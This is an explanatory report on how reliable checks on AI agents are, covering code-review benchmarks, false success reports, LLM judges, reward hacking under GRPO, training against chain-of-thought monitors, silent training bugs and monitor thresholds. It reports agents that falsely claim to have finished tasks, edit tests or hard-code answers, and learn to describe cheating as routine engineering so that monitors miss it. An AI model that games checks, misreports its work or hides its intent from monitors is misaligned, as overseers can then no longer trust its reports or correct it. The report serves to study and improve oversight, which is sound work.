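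Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, such as a planner, an engineer and a reviewer. These frameworks produced 115 of the failures, and in 87 of these the flaw first appeared in the plan or the design, before any agent had written code. In one case, the planner listed the steps for opening a file that the user names, but didn't include a step to keep users inside a safe folder. The engineer implemented the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the functions were complete. In 27 cases, the design introduced a new vulnerability. All 27 came from two frameworks that also generate configuration files and other material nobody asked for, which functional tests may never exercise.

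Reviewing agents rarely flagged the flaws in this collection. That doesn't measure how good they are, because a flaw that a reviewer caught and sent back for repair would never have entered the collection. Overlap among the failures is a separate reason to be cautious about a second agent's approval. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of vulnerability, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. Every framework used the same model, so the study can't show whether the model or the tasks caused the overlap. If the model caused it, a reviewer running on that model is likely to miss what the engineer missed, and its silence adds little evidence of safety.

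The 170 failures are 16.5% of the valid runs, but this is not the share of passing patches that hide a flaw. The runs include patches that failed the functional checks, and Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find rare types of failure. The count also excludes flaws that neither the scan nor the score flagged. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than current models.

### What maintainers make of patches that pass

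A patch can work and still be unfit for use. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts or "merges", also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with its own tests.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an early comparison of test results with human review in its *Research Update* of August 2025. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. Only one of the four got the core function wrong, but all four lacked adequate tests and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, while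 the original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average for a whole task.

Four passing patches are too few to support a general claim, and METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) therefore recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had each attempted 95 problems. The maintainers reviewed all 265 patches that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR scaled the models' results to this baseline, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed.

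These figures allow a rough estimate of the tests' recall. Of the models' 475 attempts, 210 failed the tests. After scaling, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the share that passed, which implies about 115 unacceptable patches among the 265 that passed. If all the patches that failed were unacceptable too, the tests caught 210 of about 325, a recall of 65%. A pass lowered the chance that a patch was unacceptable from 68% to 43%. The unacceptable patches include some that maintainers rejected for poor style, as well as others that broke other code or did not solve the problem, so the tests' recall for code that doesn't work is probably higher than 65%.

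METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on the maintainers' standard, made by Cognition, which builds the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Tests and other programs check most of what can be checked mechanically, including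 whether the patch changes more than it needs to, and a language model grades style and design.

One of the checks runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there could not have detected the problem. Mutation testing extends this idea by breaking code on purpose in many small ways. The maintainers also tried to get deliberately bad solutions to pass and tightened the criteria when one did. Lu and colleagues report that wrong solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Elsewhere in the same post, however, the 81% figure covers both these false positives and correct solutions that fail.

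One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the other lines straight to the error output. A user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. The patch still failed a blocker, because the message would be split between two places if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings.

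In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some criteria cover requirements that the task doesn't state but a careful developer would infer. For example, if the task describes a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

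A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that meet every condition for merging is at least as high as the score. For Fable 5.2, that share is about half or more. No maintainer reads the patches, and Cognition said at the launch that it did not plan to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check how well the grading matches maintainers' decisions.

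### When a failed test is wrong

Tests also reject good work. OpenAI hired engineers to remove faulty problems when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but many remained. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

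In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem involves improving a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single mathematical bug, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three.

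For such problems the tests' false alarm rate is very high, so a failure is little evidence that the patch is wrong. The 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500, and some of the 362 unaudited problems may also be flawed.

METR found far fewer wrongful rejections than OpenAI did. When its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. The two results are compatible because METR asked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch and looked where this was most likely. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining failures will be on flawed problems, so failing a test will become weaker evidence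 that a patch is faulty.

A pass on a flawed problem can itself be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it drew the parameter from its memory of a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The models had seen these problems in training, so a pass could reflect memorization instead of skill.

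OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests accept incomplete solutions. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review that relied on AI agents did so in only 4.1%. The best model's pass rate had by then reached 80.3%, so even if it failed only on broken tasks, it must have passed about a third of them.

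### When the agent reports that it has finished

Tasks outside software development often have no test suite, and the only sign that they are done is the agent's own report. A false success is a report of completion that the state of the system contradicts. For example, an airline's agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. Agents from eight model families talked to a simulated customer and used tools to change a database. A program then checked whether the agent had succeeded by comparing the final state of the database with the one the task required, regardless of what the agent had told the customer. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

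Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for certain phrases. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither were labeled ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
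|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The agent's report works like any other check, with an admission of failure as the warning. In the airline and retail domains together, agents failed in 22% of runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the claims were false, so a claim is evidence of success but only roughly halves the chance of failure. The share of failures that agents reported as successes varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it often argued that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

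In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, and false success almost disappears. Advani hypothesizes that agents are less likely to falsely report success when a second party can verify the result. The evidence is limited, because the figure rests on 15 cases in one domain that differs from the others in several ways. Its tasks include troubleshooting devices instead of changing bookings and refunds, and agents failed half as often. Several of the phrases used to identify false success also concern refunds and bookings, so the search may have missed some telecom cases. Testing the hypothesis would require running the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

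Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so labelling their reports doesn't require interpreting a message. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, which made their reports worthless as evidence. Of the other two designs' 1,879 failed runs with a report, 1,425 (75.8%) were reported as "success".

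Advani's counts imply that agents with these two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, and about 71% of those reports were false. Of all their runs with a report, 76% had failed, so a run reported as a success was only five percentage points less likely to have failed than the average. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations old, so these figures may not be typical of current agents.

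### Judges and detectors

A common way to check an agent's report is to have another language model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 of the customer-service runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

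The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.640, and only when Advani removed the agent's last message. Checklists and step-by-step instructions did not help. The full task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken, did not help either, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with it.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, every judge rated the honest failures as more suspicious, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30. Both groups had failed, so a judge that looked only at the outcome would have had an AUROC of about 0.5. A judge's approval is therefore least reliable when a check is most needed, because a confident false report misleads the judge as well as the customer.

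Simple statistical detectors did better. They count words and pairs of words in the record of a run, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

The detectors might merely have rediscovered the phrases Advani used to make the labels. To test this, Advani trained a detector on everything except the agent's last message. On a random split of the runs, it scored 0.924, against 0.934 for one that saw only the last message, so the signal is spread throughout the conversation. But much of the signal is specific to one business. A detector trained on airline runs and used on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain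 raised the simplest detector's score to 0.83.

The AppWorld figures, 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the best detector, are less informative, though they look even more striking. The test set contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would therefore have given both groups the same score and reached about 0.5. The detector's 0.95 shows that an agent's actions predict whether it will report success after failing. But a monitor can already read that report, and its task is to determine whether the report is true.

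In practice, a company would use a detector to choose which runs a person should review. In the customer-service data, about 7% of the runs were false successes and the rest were true ones. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags were false alarms. About 2.2% of the unflagged runs were still false successes.

Advani reports that the best judge caught 13% at the same flag rate, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that nearly half of the runs in its test were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, and on the judges' own test set the detector still led by 0.834 to 0.640. The five judges are older models, so current ones may do better. For high-stakes uses,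 Advani recommends checking the agent's claims directly against the state of the system, which neither the judges nor the detectors did.

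## How training rewards faults that go undetected

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and each attempt gets a numerical score called a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards.

When models are trained on programming and mathematics, the reward usually comes from a grader, which is a program or a second model that checks each attempt. The grader gives the full reward when it finds nothing wrong. If an agent gets a failing test to pass by editing the test, and the grader doesn't detect this, training rewards the edit as if it were good work and makes similar edits more likely. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning the reward without doing the task. Like a fault missed in an evaluation, a fault missed in training leaves the overseer with a wrong belief about the system, but it also changes the system.

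In a widely used method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that in 16 attempts the model cheats once, undetected, and tries honestly 15 times, succeeding in three. The average reward is 0.25, so the cheat and the three honest solutions each get an advantage of about 1.7, while the twelve failures each get about −0.6. Because the only cheat was rewarded but most honest attempts were not, training shifts the model towards cheating. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

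### When a shortcut pays

Let r be the grader's recall for a shortcut, g the reward for a shortcut that it misses, k the penalty for one that it catches, and h the expected reward for honest effort. The shortcut earns g with probability 1 − r and costs k with probability r, so training reinforces it when

(1 − r)g − rk > h

Solving for recall gives

r < (g − h) / (g + k)

Suppose an undetected shortcut earns a reward of 1 and honest effort earns 0.3 on average. If a detected shortcut earns nothing (k = 0), training reinforces cheating whenever recall is below 70%. If a detected shortcut earns −1 (k = 1), the threshold drops to 35%.

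| Expected reward for honest effort | Recall below which cheating pays, no penalty | The same, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 48.5% |

The grader needs to catch the largest share of cheating on the hardest tasks, where honest effort is rarely rewarded. When Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model at Tencent without any defence against cheating, early cheating emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones (*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*).

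A larger penalty lowers the recall needed to discourage cheating, but it also falls on honest work that the grader wrongly flags. With a false alarm rate f, honest effort earns (1 − f)h − fk on average. If f is 10%, h is 0.3 and k is 1, this comes to 0.17, and the recall needed rises from 35% to 41.5%. With a penalty of 4, honest effort would earn −0.13 on average, so the agent would do better to hand in nothing, if that earns zero.

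The model must also discover the shortcut, and the grader must reliably miss it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a grader for arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". After training, the model answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The model did not exploit another grading error that appeared only half the time. The condition predicts this result whenever honest effort succeeds more than half the time.

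Random grading errors do much less harm, because the model can't learn to trigger them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

Training does not amplify every repeatable error. In another surveyed study, weak tests for short programming problems raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the share of answers wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps, possibly because a wrong answer that works on only one problem teaches the model little about others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varied how many problems shared the same wrongly accepted answer and found that this sharing can either suppress or amplify reward hacking.

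### Why falling flag counts mislead

When training penalises the faults a monitor flags, the number of flags usually falls, which can look like progress even if the faults the monitor rarely catches persist. Suppose that in a thousand runs, an agent edits the tests in 50 and hard-codes the expected answers in another 50. The monitor catches 90% of the test edits but only 10% of the hard-coded answers, with no false alarms. Training then cuts the number of runs with test edits from 50 to 5, but the agent still hard-codes answers in 50.

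| Per thousand runs | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test edits | 50 | 5 | −90% |
| Hard-coded answers | 50 | 50 | none |
| All faults | 100 | 55 | −45% |
| Flags | 50 | 9.5 | −81% |
| Faults without a flag | 50 | 45.5 | −9% |

Training removed less than half of the problem, but someone who looked only at the flags would think it had removed four fifths. A run without a flag had a 5.3% chance of containing a fault before training and still had a 4.6% chance afterwards. The monitor was unchanged, but its recall fell from 50% to about 17% because most of the remaining faults are of the kind it usually misses.

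The example is also optimistic, because a recall of 10% is low enough for training to reinforce hard-coding. If hard-coding doubled to 100 runs, flags would still fall by 71%, but total faults would rise from 100 to 105.

### Training on a monitor's verdict

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. But Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in March 2025 that penalising a model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating can teach it to hide its intent instead of changing its behaviour.

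Lu and colleagues tested such a penalty on a model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it on 11,000 example solutions, of which 3,000 cheated. It then made 40,960 attempts at 256 programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as tests that it could edit. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the task's tests but failed a separate audit that did not affect the reward.

Without a penalty, the model cheated in 36.9% of its attempts. In another run, a larger model acted as a monitor, reading each attempt, including the reasoning, and a flagged attempt earned nothing. The model cheated in 39.6% of its attempts in that run. Before training was half over, the monitor was catching less than 1% of the cheats, because the model had begun to describe its shortcuts as routine engineering. The share of passing attempts in which the code matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%.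 By the last ten steps, the model was cheating in 68% of its attempts, and the monitor flagged almost none of the cheats.

The penalty in this experiment was weak. A flagged attempt lost its reward but received no further penalty, so k was 0, and at the start the model solved similar tasks honestly in only about 9% of attempts. By the condition above, the monitor needed a recall of about 91%. The condition also assumes that recall stays fixed, but here training reduced it. If the model describes the same shortcut in two ways, and the monitor flags only one description, training favours the other. Each arrangement had only one training run, so the small rise from 36.9% to 39.6% may be chance. The results show that the penalty failed to reduce cheating, but not that it increased it.

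Removing flagged tasks from training did no better. Lu and colleagues tried this with a different detector, which examined what the code did and ignored the reasoning. The detector's false alarms added up over many attempts, and by step 55 the rule had removed all but five of the 256 tasks. The detector had presumably flagged nothing on those five, yet the model cheated in 69% of its attempts during the last ten steps.

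OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally let graders read the reasoning of some recent models during training, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that its mistake had not damaged monitorability (how well an overseer can detect particular behaviour), and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that rewarding good-looking final answers may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parts of the network help produce both.

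Other stages of a model's development also affect what its reasoning reveals. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what their reasoning shows. Better initial training on text and some changes in architecture made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what their reasoning shows. Both measures of monitorability are indirect, but Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. OpenAI had earlier found that control was low and declined quickly with further training after the initial stage, so a measurement on one generation of models may not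 hold for the next.

Some of the damage seems reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gains nothing by evading one. Monitorability improved in all three kinds of damaged model they tested, including one damaged by training against a monitor.

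Cheating learned in training can also carry over to new situations. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites research, including work Anthropic published in November 2025, which found that learning to reward hack in real coding environments leads to broader misalignment, meaning other behaviour the developers did not want. Lu and colleagues saw narrower transfer. They tested the model they had trained without a penalty on two types of loophole that were new to it, and it exploited one in 52% of its attempts and the other in none.

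### What better graders and penalties achieve

Penalties can work well when they depend on evidence that the model can't easily talk its way around. Lu and colleagues tried several defences and then tested each model on 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open:

| Defence during training | Cheating during training | Cheating on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly within 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
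| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, monitor reads only the bare code | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, based on what the code does | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Repair of the exploited grader | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

When the monitor saw only the code, without reasoning or comments, the same penalty almost eliminated cheating. But the monitor wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, and because cheating had become so rare, it penalised about 86 valid solutions for every cheat it caught. The penalty based on the code's behaviour also fell on more than ten times as many valid solutions as cheats, partly because it treated correct but slow programs as suspect.

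Repair avoids this problem by leaving the reward for the suspicious attempt unchanged. A language model proposes a fix to the grader, and the system accepts it only if the task stays the same, the cheat now fails and known good solutions still pass. If the suspicious attempt was valid, no sound fix should reject it while accepting the other good solutions. In two of the training runs, 448 false alarms led to attempted repairs, and the checks rejected all of these repairs. The system also copies successful repairs to similar tasks. It looks for evidence in the code's behaviour instead of the reasoning of the model being trained, since repairing loopholes that this model openly described would give it an indirect reason to stop describing them.

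Behavioural checks miss some cheating too. A model can pass a few test cases with a formula that is wrong in general, without accessing a forbidden file. Lu and colleagues took 32 tasks with only two or three tests each, ran the passing solutions on new inputs, and added tests where the solutions disagreed. Cheating fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

Repairing the training data late may not stop a model from cheating on other tasks. When Lu and colleagues started repairs on the model that had already learned to evade the reasoning monitor, its cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. After 80 steps, it still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks with open loopholes, so its clean record on the repaired tasks was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

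These results come from one small model and short Python tasks, but other work also supports using better graders. Gupta and Joshi report that, in evaluation rather than training, hardened graders for agents' tool use cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. In another study, researchers fine-tuned a judge on phrases that had fooled it. This reduced its wrongful approvals during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that such approvals had caused. A fresh search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

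### Scoring that rewards a guess

A grader can encourage bad behaviour even if it catches every wrong answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep making confident false statements. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

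If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess pays only when

p − (1 − p)k > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely cited benchmarks such as GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Human raters, whose preferences also shape training, often favour confident answers.

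This incentive affects models only as far as developers train or select them for higher benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several training methods have reduced false statements. But the absence of a hedge (an expression of doubt) is still weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. If we treat a hedge as a warning, the likelihood ratio for the absence of a warning is 0.753 / 0.889, or about 0.85. About 44% of all the answers were wrong, compared with 40% of those without a hedge.

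### Bugs in the training run itself

The engineers who run the training also rely on warnings that may never appear. They mainly watch the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall during training. But the loss can fall despite a serious bug, because training improves the model on whatever data and calculations the program actually uses. In one case, a bug in the code that prepared inputs for the Pixtral model discarded all but the first item of each batch, and the program trained on what was left without reporting an error.

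*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines 88 such silent errors. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them, and hardware and its drivers caused 12%. One error affected BLOOM-176B, a large language model that took 384 processors three and a half months to train. The processors split most layers between them, but each kept its own copy of certain small layers, which should have stayed identical. A bug limited the size of updates on only one processor, so the copies diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating something else. They needed another nine days to merge the copies and limit the damage. In a small reproduction, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

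Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a program that learns rules from training runs believed to be correct and checks new runs against them. One rule, for example, is that copies of the same layer must match. They reproduced 20 real errors to test it:

| Method | Errors detected (of 20) |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Detectors that watch loss, accuracy and similar signals | 2 |
| Tools that check the dimensions of data | 1 |

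TrainCheck raised each of its 18 alarms within one training step of the error taking effect. The loss-based detectors caught two errors, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. If these detectors catch 10% of errors and raise no false alarms, a normal-looking loss curve lowers a 10% chance of a bug only to 9.1%. This figure is rough because Jiang and colleagues chose the errors and used the same detector settings for all of them.

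TrainCheck missed a run that stopped too early and a fault in saving the model, because it doesn't track the variables involved. When it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs, its false positive rate on programs without known bugs was below 2%. When its rules came from a less similar program, 48 of the 100 violations it reported in one faulty run were irrelevant. It also found six new bugs in training libraries.

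One of the 20 errors was silent data corruption below the level of the training program. A faulty driver lost data as processors exchanged it, and TrainCheck caught the error although the system did not report one. Processors can also calculate wrong results without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes this mostly to hidden hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use, so a machine that passed its tests when new can become faulty later. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) compares identical, fully repeatable training runs on healthy machines and on machines with real defects, so any difference between the results had to come from the corruption.

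Even when corruption disturbs the loss, the size of the disturbance is a poor guide to the harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) compared the largest change in loss after a fault with the change that remained when training ended. Faults in the calculations that determine which parts of a text the model attends to did more lasting damage than faults in most other calculations, which caused larger jumps in the loss that soon faded. An engineer who watches for jumps is therefore more likely to notice the less harmful faults.

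## What a quiet monitor shows

A company that uses AI agents usually has a monitor, often a second language model, read what each agent did and flag anything suspicious. Many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers know little about how well they work, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. Most of the time a monitor flags nothing serious, and the company has to decide how strongly that suggests its agents are behaving safely.

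### From the fault to a reader

A monitor's flag, like GitLab's backup warnings, is useless unless it reaches someone. The system must escalate the flag instead of filtering it out, and someone must read it and recognise the problem. Effective recall is therefore the product of the coverage, detection, escalation and reading rates.

Suppose the monitor covers 85% of faulty runs and flags 80% of the ones it covers, and that 90% of those flags are escalated to a person who reads and understands them.

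effective recall = 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.61

An overseer who knew only the monitor's 80% detection rate would expect silence to lower a 10% chance of a fault to 2.2%. With an effective recall of 61%, silence lowers it only to 4.1%, even if false alarms are negligible. A better monitor can fix only part of this, because effective recall would still be 77% if it detected every fault visible to it.

Companies usually state coverage as a share of traffic, but the formula requires the share of faults that occur in monitored runs. These can differ substantially, because an engineer's improvised setup may be both harder to monitor and less secure than the standard one. If the 15% of runs outside coverage contained half of all faults, effective recall would fall to 36%.

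Outsiders can seldom work out the overall chance that an attack will be flagged and brought to a human reviewer. Anthropic, for example, has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic records of attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a reviewer.

### Why rare faults push thresholds up

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that operators choose. A lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more sound runs. When faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

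Suppose 100 of 10 million runs are faulty, and the monitor has 80% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 126 is real. If the reviewers have time for 1,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about eight of the faulty runs. Now suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.001% but halves recall. The monitor then raises only about 140 alarms, so the reviewers can check them all and find 40 of the faulty runs.

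| Threshold | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms reviewed | Faulty runs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80% | 80 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Higher | 40% | 40 | 100 | 140 | 40 |

Raising the threshold halves the monitor's recall, but the reviewers find five times as many faulty runs, so they have good reason to raise it. Reading the 1,000 highest-scoring alarms first would have much the same effect. But with the higher threshold, 60 of the 100 faulty runs raise no alarm, compared with 20 before. Anyone interpreting a lack of alarms therefore needs to know the recall at the threshold in use, which may be far lower than the recall at a more sensitive setting.

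Rarity affects the reviewers too. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one. The size of the effect may differ for people reading an agent's logs, but a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms is also looking for something rare. If reviewers overlooked a quarter of the true alarms, they would catch only 30 of the 40 faulty runs flagged at the higher threshold.

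### What monitors catch in tests

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates for 22 language models acting as monitors. They collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with an acceptable response to the same task. The examples fall into three groups: safety violations, such as insecure code and help with harmful requests; sycophancy and bias, where a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is judged, for instance by hard-coding the expected results.

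Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Yang and colleagues break down these rates by type of misbehaviour for four of the monitors. Each pair of figures in the table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate. The last column is calculated from the overall rates.

| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | Likelihood ratio of silence, all types |
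|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 0.49 |

How strongly a lack of warnings suggests safety depends heavily on the type of fault. When DeepSeek-V3 flags nothing, the odds of a safety violation fall to about 2% of their earlier level, but the odds of sycophancy fall only to 42% of theirs. GPT-4o-mini has the opposite weakness and misses almost half of the safety violations, which are the easiest type for most monitors to detect.

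Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdict as a monitor reduced the share of misbehaviour it missed from 15% to 7%, but raised its false alarm rate from 36% to 58%. Yang and colleagues conclude that changes to the prompt mainly trade one error for the other. Qwen3-14B is an exception in their results, since the request for evidence lowered both its miss rate, from 30% to 20%, and its false alarm rate, from 39% to 36%.

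Training a monitor on known faults can make its recall look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. A team that tested this monitor only on insecure code would think it nearly perfect. Training the model on their whole collection of 153,581 examples still left its miss rate on specification gaming at 70%.

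Most of these monitors are small or cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. For harmful requests, the "acceptable" response was the one of two that human raters preferred, so it could still be objectionable.

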